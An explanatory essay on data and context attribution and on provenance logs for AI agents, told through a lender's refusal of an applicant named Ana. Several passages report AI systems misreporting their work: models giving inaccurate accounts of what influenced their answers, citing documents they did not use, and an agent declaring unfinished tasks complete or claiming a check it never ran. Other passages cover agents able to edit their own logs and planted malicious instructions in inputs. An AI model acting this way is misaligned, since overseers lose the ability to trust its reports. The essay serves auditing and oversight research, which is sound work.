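A simpler approach is to search the training data for text that resembles the output. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. It does not use the model, so a match shows that the text was in the training data but not that it affected the output. Even so, BM25 often finds the source of a fact more reliably than influence functions do.

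Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, examined why. They trained an open four-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns the same value, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. TRAK, an influence-style method, found about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but under 10% when each appeared in 50. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. BM25 performed well throughout, helped by the unusual names in the invented facts.

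Yu and colleagues found that the evidence in each document was concentrated in a few words, and that the methods obscured it by averaging over the whole text. The usual measure of error makes this worse, because a word that the model already predicts with 99% probability gets only 1% of the weight it would have if the log-odds were used instead. With the log-odds and only the ten highest-scoring words per document, one simple method found all of the right documents, up from 1%. On another benchmark, changing the error measure alone improved the results of retraining tests by up to 4.9 times.

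If 50 training documents state the same fact, the leave-one-out effect of each is correctly close to zero, but someone who asks where the model learned the fact wants all 50. Even a perfect method would have to choose between reporting those near-zero effects and listing all 50 documents.

Retraining is the most direct check on attribution scores. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) describes a common test, the linear datamodelling score. Researchers train models on different subsets of the data, predict each model's behaviour by adding up the scores of the examples in its subset, and measure how well the predictions correlate with the models' actual behaviour. A sum cannot represent cases where either of two documents would be enough to produce the behaviour. Correlation also ignores scale, so a method that made every effect ten times too large could still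 get a perfect result.

Because retraining takes so much compute, *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) relies mainly on a less demanding substitute, the tail-patch score, and uses full retraining to validate it. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* trained 270 small models without various groups of sentences. According to Sindlinger and colleagues' summary, removing the most influential sentences reduced accuracy more than removing the same number at random. The paper itself warns that this does not show that the scores predict the size of the effect. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data.

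Methods that follow the training run step by step, such as SOURCE and MAGIC, could come closer to the true leave-one-out effect. Sindlinger and colleagues left them out because they scale poorly to many outputs. Poor scaling would matter less for a single complaint like Ana's, but SOURCE found fewer than 35% of the right documents in the invented-function test by Yu and colleagues.

Ana's lender doesn't need an estimate, because a model with four numbers takes seconds to retrain. The lender could leave out a suspicious group of loans, retrain the model and report the new score. With a large language model, hardly anyone can afford to do this for one applicant, so an estimate would go unchecked. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports a desired claim. A lender that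 wanted to clear a disputed set of loans could run several methods and show the court the most convenient result, so its records should include every method it tried.

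## Which text a language model's answer rests on

Hardly anyone can retrain a large language model to see which data mattered, but anyone who can use the model can ask it the same question about a shorter text. This helps when an answer comes from documents in the model's input. Suppose Ana's lender stops using its flag query. Its software now gives a language model the following text and asks whether Ana has an account with a missed payment:

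| Sentence | Text |
|---|---|
| s1 | Ana applied for a loan in March. |
| s2 | Ana holds account c1, with a balance of 4. |
| s3 | Ana holds account c2, with a balance of 9. |
| s4 | One bureau reports a missed payment on c1. |
| s5 | Another bureau reports a missed payment on c1. |
| s6 | One bureau reports a missed payment on c2. |

The model answers "yes" and the lender flags her. The answer has no provenance polynomial, because no join or projection produced it. An investigator has only the text, the question and the answer.

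Six sentences are quick to read, but real files are longer. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) describes journalists who are building a statewide database of police use of force from 1.5 million pages. A model can extract the officers' names from a 35-page document in seconds, but somebody then has to search the document to check them.

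### Asking the model, or searching for similar text

The simplest approach is to ask the model which sentences led to its answer. Another is to use search software to pick the passages most similar to the question and the answer. Lin and colleagues tested both approaches on 500 questions from each of five collections, which covered scientific papers, Wikipedia texts, legal contracts and medical texts. They gave a model only the selected text and checked whether it returned the same answer.

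| Source of the evidence | How often it reproduced the answer |
|---|---|
| gpt-4o, asked for its sentences | 74% on average |
| gpt-4o-mini, asked for its sentences | 65% on average |
| gemini-2-flash, asked for its sentences | 53% on average |
| Search, 1% of the text | 9% to 23%, depending on the collection |
| Search, 10% of the text | 49% to 78%, depending on the collection |

Newer language models are much better at quoting than older ones. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), Claude Opus 5 attached word-for-word quotes to 98% of its clinical claims and Gemini 3.8 Flash to all of them. A reader can easily find a quote in the source, but finding it does not show that the quote would be enough to produce the claim.

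Newer models still don't reliably report what influenced their answers. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) examined cases where a suggestion in the input had influenced the answer. Claude Opus 5.5 attributed its answer to the suggestion in 10% of these cases, GPT-6.1-sol in 17% and GPT-5.5 in 55%. However, GPT-5.5 also named the suggestion in 23% of the cases where it had made no difference.

### Evidence that reproduces the answer

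Lin and colleagues define evidence by a test that anyone with access to the model can repeat. Let T be the text, Q the question, L the model and A = L(T, Q) its answer. P is a selection of sentences from T in their original order.

- P is a verifiable provenance if L(P, Q) is equivalent to A.
- P is minimal if removing any single sentence from it changes the answer.
- P is strictly minimal if no smaller selection from it gives the answer.

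If the model reads Ana's file correctly, the strictly minimal selections are {s2, s4}, {s2, s5} and {s3, s6}, which match the three witnesses of the flag.

Minimal and strictly minimal selections can differ because adding text can make a model lose an answer, and adding more can bring it back. Suppose that, of all the selections from four sentences, only {s1}, {s1, s2, s3} and the full text give the answer. Then {s1, s2, s3} is minimal, because removing any one sentence loses the answer, but it is not strictly minimal, because s1 alone gives the answer. Software testers have the same problem when they shorten an input that crashes a program. They usually settle for a "1-minimal" input, which stops causing the crash if any single element is removed, as *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025) explains.

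How much this matters depends on the task, meaning the combination of question, text and model. A task is strongly monotonic if adding sentences to a verifiable provenance never changes the answer. It is weakly monotonic if, starting from any verifiable provenance, one can add the remaining sentences one at a time, in some order, without ever changing the answer.

Suppose Ana's file had a seventh sentence, "The bureau has withdrawn its report on c2." The full text would still give "yes" because of c1, and so would {s3, s6}, but {s3, s6, s7} would give "no". The task would no longer be strongly monotonic, but it would still be weakly monotonic, because adding s2 and s4 before s7 keeps the answer at "yes".

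In a strongly monotonic task, every minimal selection is strictly minimal. Lin and colleagues state this for weakly monotonic tasks too, but their definition does not guarantee it. For example, suppose a text has four sentences and the answer comes only from {s1}, {s1, s4}, {s1, s3, s4}, {s1, s2, s3} and the full text. The task is weakly monotonic because we can start with {s1} and add s4, s3 and s2 in that order without losing the answer. The selection {s1, s2, s3} is minimal, since removing any one sentence loses the answer, but it is not strictly minimal, since s1 is enough by itself.

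### Shortening Ana's file

Trying every selection of sentences would take 64 questions for a six-sentence text and far too many for a text of a few hundred sentences. Starting from the full text and removing one sentence at a time is feasible but slow. On scientific papers of about 9,000 tokens, this method took more than two hours and cost over 100 times as much as the original question.

BLIP, the system that Lin and colleagues built, first prunes the text in large pieces and then refines what is left. It normally divides a text into 20 blocks, but three are enough for Ana's file:

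1. BLIP ranks the blocks by how relevant they look to the question and the answer. Suppose {s5, s6} comes first, because both sentences mention missed payments, followed by {s3, s4} and {s1, s2}.
2. It asks the question about {s5, s6} alone. Neither sentence mentions Ana, so the model cannot answer "yes".
3. It adds {s3, s4}. The text now links Ana to c2 and c2 to a missed payment, so the model answers "yes" and pruning stops.
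4. It tries to remove the remaining sentences one by one, starting from the end.

| Sentence removed | Text left | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| s6 | s3, s4, s5 | No | s6 stays |
| s5 | s3, s4, s6 | Yes | s5 goes |
| s4 | s3, s6 | Yes | s4 goes |
| s3 | s6 | No | s3 stays |

BLIP then tries again to remove s6 and s3, because in a non-monotonic task a sentence may become unnecessary once others are removed. Neither can be removed, so the result is {s3, s6}, after eight extra questions.

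Working from the end saves money because successive questions begin with the same text, and providers charge a half or a quarter of the normal price for text they have just processed. For longer texts, BLIP removes one sentence, then two, then four, and goes back to one whenever the answer changes. If the evidence is spread over many blocks, adding them one at a time becomes expensive, so after about eight of 20 blocks BLIP switches to a binary search over the ranking.

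The evidence for Ana's flag is her namesake's account. An investigator would find the error immediately, but might wrongly conclude that the flag has no other basis. If the ranking instead puts {s1, s2} first and {s3, s4} second, the same procedure ends with {s2, s4}, and c2 does not appear. Both results satisfy the definition.

BLIP can also look for several minimal selections by repeatedly cutting the text in half and continuing with the parts that seem most likely to give the answer. Searching for up to five selections raised the cost from about 1.3 to 1.8 times the cost of the original question. But BLIP can miss a selection if a cut separates its sentences. If each sentence of Ana's file were its own block, BLIP would cut the file after s4 and find {s2, s4} in the first part, but miss {s3, s6}.

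### What the tests found

The recommended version of BLIP produced the following results with gpt-4o-mini:

| Collection | Evidence as a share of the text | Cost compared with the original question | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers (Qasper) | 3.3% | 1.3 | 8.0 s |
| Wikipedia (NL_DEV) | 4.6% | 1.1 | 8.3 s |
| Wikipedia (HotpotQA) | 7.9% | 1.1 | 4.0 s |
| Legal contracts (CUAD) | 2.8% | 1.4 | 9.8 s |
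| Medical texts (PubMedQA) | 11.3% | 1.2 | 4.2 s |

The search adds to the time needed to answer the original question, so an answer with evidence takes a little over twice as long as an answer alone. These times don't include preparing the ranking.

BLIP's evidence reproduced the answer every time because BLIP is designed to return only text that has passed the same check the researchers use for scoring.

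For answers such as "yes" or a postcode, a program can do the check by comparing the two texts directly. For other answers, a language model judges whether the texts mean the same thing. On 2,000 pairs of sentences with known labels, five models were right between 90% and 97% of the time. If the model wrongly accepts a different answer, BLIP deletes a sentence that it should have kept.

The model's answer may also change between runs. Lin and colleagues asked 500 questions 50 times each with random word choice switched off. The most common answer made up 93% to 99% of the runs when they compared the answers word for word, and 97% to 99.8% when a judge compared their meaning. Rounding, which also affects replays, probably explains most of the differences.

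To measure strong monotonicity, the team added random sentences to a minimal selection, 100 times per question. On average, the answer stayed the same in 88% to 94% of trials, depending on the model. The paper reports these figures as the share of strongly monotonic tasks, but a task qualifies only if every addition preserves the answer, so the true share may be much lower. To measure weak monotonicity, the team searched for a path from the minimal selection to the full text and found one in 97% to 99% of tasks.

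The strongest evidence for BLIP comes from questions about tables, where the researchers knew which records the answer depended on. BLIP selected all of these records for every question, and selected nothing else for 96% to 100% of the questions. When the three models listed the records themselves, they got exactly the right set for 58% to 83% of the questions.

In a user study, eight people rated evidence for answers about a police report, a legal document, a scientific paper and a financial report. They gave BLIP's evidence an average of 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.1 for the results of a similarity search. They thought BLIP's evidence contained the right amount of information in 82% of cases, compared with 21% for the search results. The ratings do not measure whether the evidence helped people catch wrong answers.

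### Enough for the model, but not for a person

The guarantee is only that this model, given these sentences, returned an answer that the judge accepted as the same as its answer from the full text. The answer may still be false, and the model may not have relied on these sentences when it read all of it.

Lin and colleagues give the example of averaging the numbers from 1 to 5. The answer is 3, which is also the average of the number 3 alone, so "3" is a minimal provenance. Similarly, the model could name 9 as Ana's largest balance from s3 alone, and the evidence would then omit the account that 9 has to be compared with. The researchers therefore recommend BLIP mainly for questions that positive queries can express, and for counts and sums that can only grow.

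Negative answers are harder to trace to specific text. If the lender asks whether Ana has an open dispute, "no" depends on the whole file, because a dispute could be anywhere in it. But a model may also answer "no" when given a single irrelevant sentence, or no text at all.

A selection can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. If the question is when a scientific paper was published, BLIP might return an entry from the paper's reference list that has the same year. With the seventh sentence in Ana's file, BLIP could still return {s3, s6} and leave out the sentence about the withdrawn report. An investigator who read only those two sentences would not know that the bureau had withdrawn the report.

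The model may also accept evidence that a person would not. One selection in the user study named someone as the "involved officer", which left readers unsure whether this officer had used force. The problem is older than language models. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) removed words from the inputs of neural networks as long as the prediction stayed the same. Often only one or two words were left, and they looked almost random to people. BLIP removes whole sentences, so its evidence is at least readable.

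Wrong answers have verifiable provenance too. Suppose s6 reported a *late fee* on c2 and the model misread this as a missed payment. BLIP could still return s3 and s6. Tracing wrong answers is perhaps its best use, because a person who reads the two sentences can see the mistake.

### Measuring which sentences affected the answer

BLIP looks for a set of sentences that is sufficient for the answer, whereas context attribution scores each part of the input by how much it affected the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes contributive attribution, which finds the sources that caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support it. If a model misreads a sentence, that sentence caused the resulting claim even if nothing in the text supports it.

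The method removes about half of the sentences at random, measures the probability p that the model would still give its original answer, and repeats this many times. It then fits a linear formula that predicts log(p / (1 − p)) from which sentences were present. A penalty sets most of the weights to zero, and the remaining weights are the sentences' scores. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

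Unlike BLIP, ContextCite needs the probabilities of the model's words, and it does not guarantee that the highest-scoring sentences reproduce the answer. But it is good at finding a single strong influence. When the researchers hid malicious instructions in the text, ContextCite ranked those instructions first in more than 95% of cases.

A simplified version shows how the methods differ on Ana's file. It counts "yes" as 1 and anything else as 0, and averages the effect of each sentence over all possible selections of the others:

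| Sentence | Effect of removing it from the full text | Average effect over all selections | In BLIP's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| s2 | 0 | 0.56 | No |
| s3 | 0 | 0.31 | Yes |
| s4 | 0 | 0.19 | No |
| s5 | 0 | 0.19 | No |
| s6 | 0 | 0.31 | Yes |

As with the records behind the flag query, no single sentence is necessary. The average effects rank s2 first because it can combine with either s4 or s5, but BLIP's set does not contain s2. The average effects are more useful for finding everything that supports the flag, while BLIP's set is easier for a reader to check.

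Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, combine sufficiency and necessity. For an answer R, the full text C and a set of cited sentences E, they calculate

log p(R | E) − log p(R | C without E).

A citation scores high if the cited sentences are enough for the answer and the rest of the text is not. For Ana, {s3, s6} would score poorly, because s2 and s4 still give a "yes" when s3 and s6 are removed. To score high, a citation must include at least one sentence about each account, so an investigator would see both. Using this score to choose the best of ten candidate citations, and training the model on the choices, improved a combined measure of precision and completeness by up to 5.3 points.

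Removing each part of a long text separately takes many model runs. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) estimate all these effects with a number of runs that doesn't depend on the length of the text. For an error of about ε, their method needs on the order of √log(1/ε) / ε runs, and they proved that no method of the same general kind can do better. Instead of removing a part, they give it a weight from 0 (present) to 1 (gone) and use derivatives of the output with respect to these weights to estimate how the output would change. The guarantee requires the higher derivatives to shrink quickly, which they call stability. Measurements on a small language model were consistent with this. The method needs access to the model's internals, which a lender that rents a model does not have. For Ana's file, even perfect estimates would be the column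 of zeros.

In practice, too, the documents a model cites can differ from those that affect its answer. In an example from *ProvenAI* (2026), a model cited exactly the two documents that the benchmark lists as evidence. Removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or its citations, but removing one of the two cited documents had little effect.

### Documents or memory

A model may also give an answer it learned in training and then find a passage to cite. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this post-rationalization. The citation can still be accurate, so a reader who checks it will find nothing wrong.

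Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether a model's claims came from the documents it was given or from memory. They replaced a fact in the documents, such as a year, with a false one wherever it appeared, and asked the question again. If the model answered with the false year, it had used the documents, and if it answered with the true one, it had used its memory. Across six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the testable claims came from memory. The larger models mostly cited a document for these claims as often as for the others.

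One model relied on memory for 4.6% of claims when the false year in the source was two to five years off, and for 16.3% when it was more than a century off. In about a quarter of the largest model's cases, its answers gave both years and disputed the source.

The usual programs that test whether a passage supports a claim did no better than guessing at detecting answers from memory, and neither did ContextCite on the one model where the team ran it. The best signal compared the model's probabilities for the disputed word with and without the documents. But this comparison mostly shows whether the model could already produce the fact, which doesn't mean it answered from memory. One model could give the answer for 220 claims without any documents, yet it followed the altered documents on 191 of them.

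Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trained models on some of the documents they later put in the input. For methods that rely on the probability of the answer, including ContextCite, these documents' scores fell after training, because removing a document has less effect if the model has learned its contents. When the researchers used the scores to distinguish documents the model had trained on from new ones, the best result was 52%, where guessing gives 50%.

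Training a model to give correct answers does not necessarily make its citations more faithful. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) compared a model with three search agents that developers had trained from it by rewarding correct answers. About one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia, and none of the agents did better than the original model.

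BLIP offers limited protection against answers that come from the model's training rather than the text. If the model gives the same answer with no text, no single sentence can be a minimal provenance, because removing it would not change the answer. An investigator can check this by asking the question without the file. The risk is small for Ana's balances, which are unlikely to be in any training data. It is greater for a company that applies for a loan, because the model may have learned the company's published accounts from an earlier year.

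## Records of decisions made by AI agents

In every version of Ana's refusal so far, a person had decided which steps would run. The language model that read her file only answered a fixed question about text that the lender's software had assembled. An AI agent is a program in which a language model also chooses the steps. The model picks an action, such as a database search, reads the result and picks the next action, until it marks the task as finished.

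Suppose the lender hands Ana's application to such an agent. The agent can search accounts, query the credit bureaus, run the scoring model and look up the lender's rules. These forbid it to approve anyone with a missed payment who scores below 0.6. It can refuse such applicants or pass them to a loan officer. Its run might look like this:

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the accounts by Ana's name | c1, and c2 with a staff remark: "does not answer letters" |
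| 2 | Ask one bureau about c1 and c2 | m1 and m3 |
| 3 | Ask another bureau about c1 | m2 |
| 4 | Run the scoring model on income 30, debt 13, missed payments 3 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Look up the rule | Below 0.6: refuse or pass on |
| 6 | Refuse | A letter to Ana |

### A workflow that nobody planned

Workflow researchers distinguish prospective provenance, the planned steps, from retrospective provenance, the steps that actually ran (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025, *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance*). With the lender's old system, an auditor could compare the two and notice a skipped step. With the agent, the auditor has no plan to compare against, or at most one that the model wrote itself.

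The error that led to Ana's rejection happened in step 1, when the agent searched by name and found the namesake's account. A search by customer number would have returned only c1, and she would have scored 0.77. In the old system, an engineer chose how to match accounts to people, and that choice applied to everyone. Now the choice is a model output, and it may differ for the next applicant.

Alnasir describes four degrees to which a model can take part in a workflow:

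- It computes a result in a fixed sequence of steps, like Ana's scoring formula.
- It picks one of several prepared alternatives, such as refusing her or passing her on.
- It keeps changing the work under way by adding, cancelling or adjusting tasks, as the agent does with its searches.
- It also learns from the results, so that the model changes during the workflow.

When a model chooses between alternatives, the log must contain both everything required to replay the choice and the branch that followed. For an agent, this applies to every step. The input also grows at each step, because the model usually receives the results of all earlier steps with each new request.

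A log of actions also leaves out actions the agent could have taken but didn't. To find out whether the agent could have searched by customer number, an investigator needs the text the model received before step 1, including the list of available tools.

### Influence without support

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, defines execution provenance as a typed graph of an agent's run, in which every link is labelled with the kind of relation. The graph's nodes are either evidence units or execution units. Evidence units, such as a prompt, a tool's output or a refusal letter, have content that can be compared with other content. Execution units, such as a tool call, are events with an actor and a time. The account search in step 1 is an execution unit, and the accounts it returned are evidence units.

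The survey defines nine relations in four families:

| Family | Relations | How to establish them | In Ana's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic support | Support, contradict, invalidate | Compare the contents | The score and the rule support the refusal |
| Derivation | Derive | Check whether one content is a transformation of the other | The debt of 13 derives from the balances 4 and 9 |
| Causal dependence | Trigger, depend on | Usually, change something and replay the step | The choice to refuse may depend on the remark about letters |
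| Procedure | Use, generate, update | Mostly, read the log | The scoring tool used 13 and generated 0.50 |

The order of events does not establish a relation between them, so the fact that step 3 came after step 2 does not show that step 2 caused it.

Evidence tracing is a view of this graph that keeps only the links for support, contradiction, invalidation and derivation, leaving out causal and procedural links. It also adds candidate links where content flowed from a source into a claim but nobody has recorded whether the source supports that claim.

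The staff remark on c2 shows why the distinction matters. Suppose somebody replays step 6 many times, and the agent mostly refuses Ana when the remark is in the input but mostly passes her to a loan officer when it is not. The refusal then depends on the remark, but the remark does not support it, because a stranger's unanswered letters are no reason to refuse Ana a loan.

Evidence tracing would show only the score and the rule, which do support the refusal. The evidence would look the same if the agent refused another applicant on the same score and her file contained no such remark. An auditor who saw only this evidence would accept both refusals. Evidence tracing can also include a document because it supports the decision, even though the agent would have made the same decision without it.

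Wang and colleagues also label each link by its origin. Instrumented links come from the software that runs the agent. Inferred links come from a later judgement by a person or a model, or from an experiment such as a replay. Declared links, the weakest kind, come from the agent itself, for example when it cites a rule.

These origins affect what is worth logging. A log of every token would take up far more space than a log of every step, but it would contain no judgements about support and no test of what depended on what. The survey therefore recommends logging steps and spending the rest of the budget on the means to replay them and on people who judge support by a fixed standard. A lender that cannot replay the agent's steps can show what information the agent had, but not which parts of it affected the decision.

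### Recording the run as it happens

Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, show how to record an agent's run in PROV, the W3C's format for graphs of entities, activities and agents. They add concepts from the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to tools. In Ana's case, the main parts would be:

| Part of the run | Type in PROV-AGENT | Kind of PROV node | Links |
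|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | AIAgent | Agent | – |
| The text sent to the language model | Prompt | Entity | Used by the model call |
| The model's name, provider and settings | AIModel | Entity | Used by the model call |
| One call to the language model | AIModelInvocation | Activity | Used the prompt and the model |
| The reply | ResponseData | Entity | Generated by the call, attributed to the agent |
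| One run of the account search | AgentTool | Activity | Associated with the agent, informed by the model call |
| c1 and c2, as returned | DomainData | Entity | Generated by the search, attributed to the agent |

Developers add a short marker to the code of each tool, and the software logs the inputs and outputs whenever the tool runs. A wrapper around the language model captures every prompt and reply that passes through it. These records go into the same database as those from the ordinary steps of the workflow, so an investigator can trace data from a sensor or a bureau through the agent to the final result.

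The team's example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US. For each layer, a physics simulation predicts the results of several control settings, a program scores them, and a language model picks one. Each choice influences the next, so an early mistake can affect thousands of layers. Five sample queries trace a choice back to the sensor data, retrieve the prompt and reply behind a surprising choice, or find everything that a faulty choice affected. Ana's lender could use the same kinds of query to trace the refusal back to the name search.

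The evaluation is only a demonstration. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, so the team ran the queries on a workflow that imitates it. The paper gives no figures on overhead or missing links. The steps also run in the same order for every layer. The model chooses a setting but not the next step, so the example does not test the harder case of reconstructing a run in which an agent chooses its own steps.

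Another weakness is that a prompt is one large entity. By step 6, it would probably contain Ana's application, both accounts, the remark, the reports, the score and the rule. The graph would show that the refusal came from a call that used all of these, which is as uninformative as the lineage of a score from a large model. One sample query for the reasoning behind a choice also returns the model's reply. In the survey's terms, any link an investigator takes from that reply is declared.

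### Rebuilding the graph from a log

Many agents leave only a chronological log. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTTRAILS*, present a system that builds a provenance graph from such a log afterwards, without changing the agent's code:

1. It extracts identifying strings from each tool's output, such as file names, web addresses and ID numbers. If a later call contains one of these strings in its arguments, the system links the two.
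2. It looks for weaker signs of a connection, such as shared values or search terms, and stores them as candidates.
3. A language model proposes changes to the draft graph. The software accepts only changes that respect the order of events and the format of the graph.

The three kinds of link remain distinguishable, so a reader can decide how far to trust each one.

In Ana's run, the bureau query in step 2 would contain the number of account c2, so the system would link it to the search that returned c2. The debt is harder to link, because the model added 4 and 9 itself and passed 13 to the scoring tool. No earlier output contains 13, so an exact match would find nothing. The link from the namesake's balance to the score, which matters most in this case, would depend on the weaker signs or on the language model's guess. A log made during the run would at least contain the prompt with both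 balances.

The team marked 234 dependencies by hand in ten logs and calls its first results promising, but it has not yet published the figures on how often the method finds the right links.

AgentTrails can also merge several runs of the same task into one graph and count how many runs share each step. In one example, the best of three runs of a gene analysis went directly from the data to the result, while the other two took less direct routes. Merging runs would also help with Ana's complaint. If the lender ran the agent on her application 50 times, a merged graph would show how often it searched by name. Even a perfect log of the original run could not show this, because it records only one choice.

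### Declaring the dependencies in advance

Rosen and Rosen's system, which returns stored results when nothing relevant has changed, uses what they call execution lineage to fix the dependencies before the run. Each step must declare which earlier outputs it may read, and the software withholds everything else. The step that decides whether to refuse Ana or pass her on would receive the score, the missed payments and the rule, but not the remark about letters. The remark therefore could not affect the choice, and nobody would need replays to check.

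The researchers tested the effect of editing a document in the middle of the chain. They added a budget limit to the criteria for a policy memo and ran each of three systems three times. All three systems put the limit into the final memo. Execution lineage also updated the plan between the criteria and the memo, and left the earlier documents untouched. It scored 1.00 for consistency between the documents, compared with 0.50 for the other two systems, which regenerated the memo in a single model call. Execution lineage took 74 seconds, while the others took 31 and 39.

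Anyone who read only the final memos would have rated the three systems equally. The comparison gave execution lineage an advantage because the other two systems received no list of dependencies. The figures are also rough, since each system had only three runs.

Declaring dependencies in advance prevents the model from adding steps of its own. For example, the agent could not query a second credit bureau unless someone had planned that query. This is probably an advantage for routine credit decisions, and it brings the lender close to a fixed workflow again. It suits a fraud investigation less well, because each finding determines where to look next.

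### The right outcome on the wrong grounds

Suppose the search for the rule in step 5 returns both the rule in force, which has a threshold of 0.6, and a draft with a threshold of 0.7. Ana's score of 0.50 is below both, so the agent refuses her whichever one it cites. But if it cites the draft, and the lender later lowers the threshold to 0.5 and reopens all refusals that cite the old rule, the lender will miss Ana's refusal even though her score would now be high enough.

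*Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) describes MATRIX, a system Salas built for such cases. Ordinary software around a language model keeps versions of policies and facts, and links them to decisions, tasks and proof that the tasks are complete. Salas wrote the test scenarios for most of the experiments and usually ran each one three times with Phi-4, a small language model. The results show that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often the problems occur in real companies.

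The first experiment used five scenarios and 13 documents, including drafts, expired waivers and exceptions for other cases. A plain agent that searched the documents and answered chose the expected action in all 15 runs. In six of them, it cited a document that did not govern the case. All six were in the two scenarios with no governing policy, where the agent should have cited nothing.

Salas compared this agent with two versions of MATRIX in which the model first judged which documents applied. One version did this only when a planning step called for it and made no such errors, while the other always did it and made two. The first version avoided three of the plain agent's six errors because it did not search for policies in a harmless case. Both versions made more model calls, 21 and 26 instead of 15, so the extra checking may explain the improvement as well as the record-keeping does.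 A stronger model would probably make fewer of these errors, but the lender would still need to know which policy the agent relied on.

The second experiment concerned tasks that an agent only claims to have completed. Taking on a new supplier required six tasks, and Salas left out the required proof for one of them. The plain agent declared all six finished in all three runs, even though it had reviewed its own plan. MATRIX kept the task open until valid proof arrived. Ana's agent might report that it had checked who owned both accounts. If the log has no entry for that check, the lender should treat it as unfinished.

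In the third experiment, a privacy policy changed after the agent had completed six tasks, only one of which depended on it. In each of three runs, the comparison system repeated all six tasks as a precaution, while MATRIX repeated only one. Both ended with up-to-date results. The six-to-one ratio is specific to this scenario. The method carries over to other cases, but it relies on the links between decisions and the information they depend on. If a link is missing, an outdated decision that a full rerun would have caught stays in place.

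The last experiment tested a rule that stops the agent when a required kind of policy document is missing from the file. On Salas's own scenarios, the rule stopped all 12 incomplete runs and none of the 120 complete ones. Salas then had separate AI instances write 30 new files and others review them without seeing the rule. The reviewers judged 23 files incomplete and seven complete. The rule blocked all 30, so its sensitivity (the share of incomplete files it caught) was 1.00 and its specificity (the share of complete files it let through) was zero.

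A program that blocked every file without reading it would have scored the same. After Salas adjusted how the rule interpreted the files, the rule still let through only three of 20 complete ones. The software had enforced the rule exactly, but the rule did not fit files that someone else had written. A lender that tests its provenance graphs for completeness, as Sharma and Kunkel propose, could have the same problem when its files change.

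### Who writes the log

If an agent writes its own log, an investigator needs something to check that log against. In *K-Dense BYOK*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) describe a research assistant from their own company that keeps two separate records. The agent records its hypotheses, methods and decisions in a notebook. The application observes the agent's actions and records them in a log that the agent has no tool for writing to.

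For each file the agent reads or writes, the log also contains a hash, a short code that changes whenever the file's contents do. If the agent cites a chart in its notebook and later regenerates the chart, the application can warn that the citation refers to an older version.

The application cannot always tell which action changed a file, so it labels each link:

- Observed means that the tool named the file, or that a comparison of the folder before and after the action revealed the change.
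- Inferred means that a neighbouring action could also have made the change.
- Declared means that only the model asserted the link. The application never upgrades this label.

In Ana's case, the notebook might contain the sentence "Confirmed that both accounts belong to the applicant", while the log contains one search by name and no check of the owner. This contradiction would lead an investigator to c2. The notebook alone would have suggested that the agent had checked ownership, and the log alone would not have shown that the agent regarded the matter as settled. Comparing the two does not establish whether the model's stated reasons match what drove its output.

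A log kept by an outside observer is also incomplete. The K-Dense log does not include software versions or work on remote machines, and it cannot show what a command did internally. If a helper agent hands work to another helper, the log does not record the second helper.

The separation is also weak because the agent runs commands with the same permissions as the user. The developers warn that the operating system will not stop the agent from reading the user's saved passwords. It presumably would not stop a command from editing the log either, since the log is a text file in the project folder.

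### What a hash chain proves

Brueckner and colleagues call their notebook hash-chained. In general, a hash chain is a log in which the code for each entry covers both the entry and the code before it:

h₁ = H(entry 1), h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁), h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂), …

If the lender later deletes c2 from the first entry of Ana's log, that entry no longer matches h₁. If the lender then corrects h₁, the next entry no longer matches h₂, and so on to the end of the log.

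But the lender runs the software, so it could change an entry and quickly recompute the whole chain. The chain protects Ana only if somebody else has a code from before the change. If the lender printed h₆ on her refusal letter, a court could compare it with the log. A match would show that nobody had altered, removed or reordered any of the first six entries since the letter went out. Checking later entries would require a later code.

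A match would not show that the entries were true when the software wrote them. The first entry would list c2 as one of Ana's accounts and still have a valid code. A match also would not show that the log is complete, because an action the software never logged leaves no gap in the chain. Wang and colleagues add that protecting a log against alteration does not make a judgement in it correct, such as a link stating that a draft rule supports the refusal.

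Hash chains also conflict with the right to erasure. If the namesake has the balance of 9 deleted, the entry changes and the chain breaks. The lender could avoid this by storing the contents separately and putting only their hashes in the chain, with a random number added to each entry's contents before hashing so that nobody can find a balance by trying likely amounts. Wang and colleagues suggest protecting only the graph's nodes, links and order. This may reveal deletions and reordering without disclosing anything private, but a court could no longer check what the lender had erased.

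### Three gaps

The survey found little reporting of logs that resist later alteration. Wang and colleagues point out that an ordinary log is good enough for debugging, where the people who write it also read it, but not for an audit. Ana's lender would write the log, and she or a court would have to rely on it.

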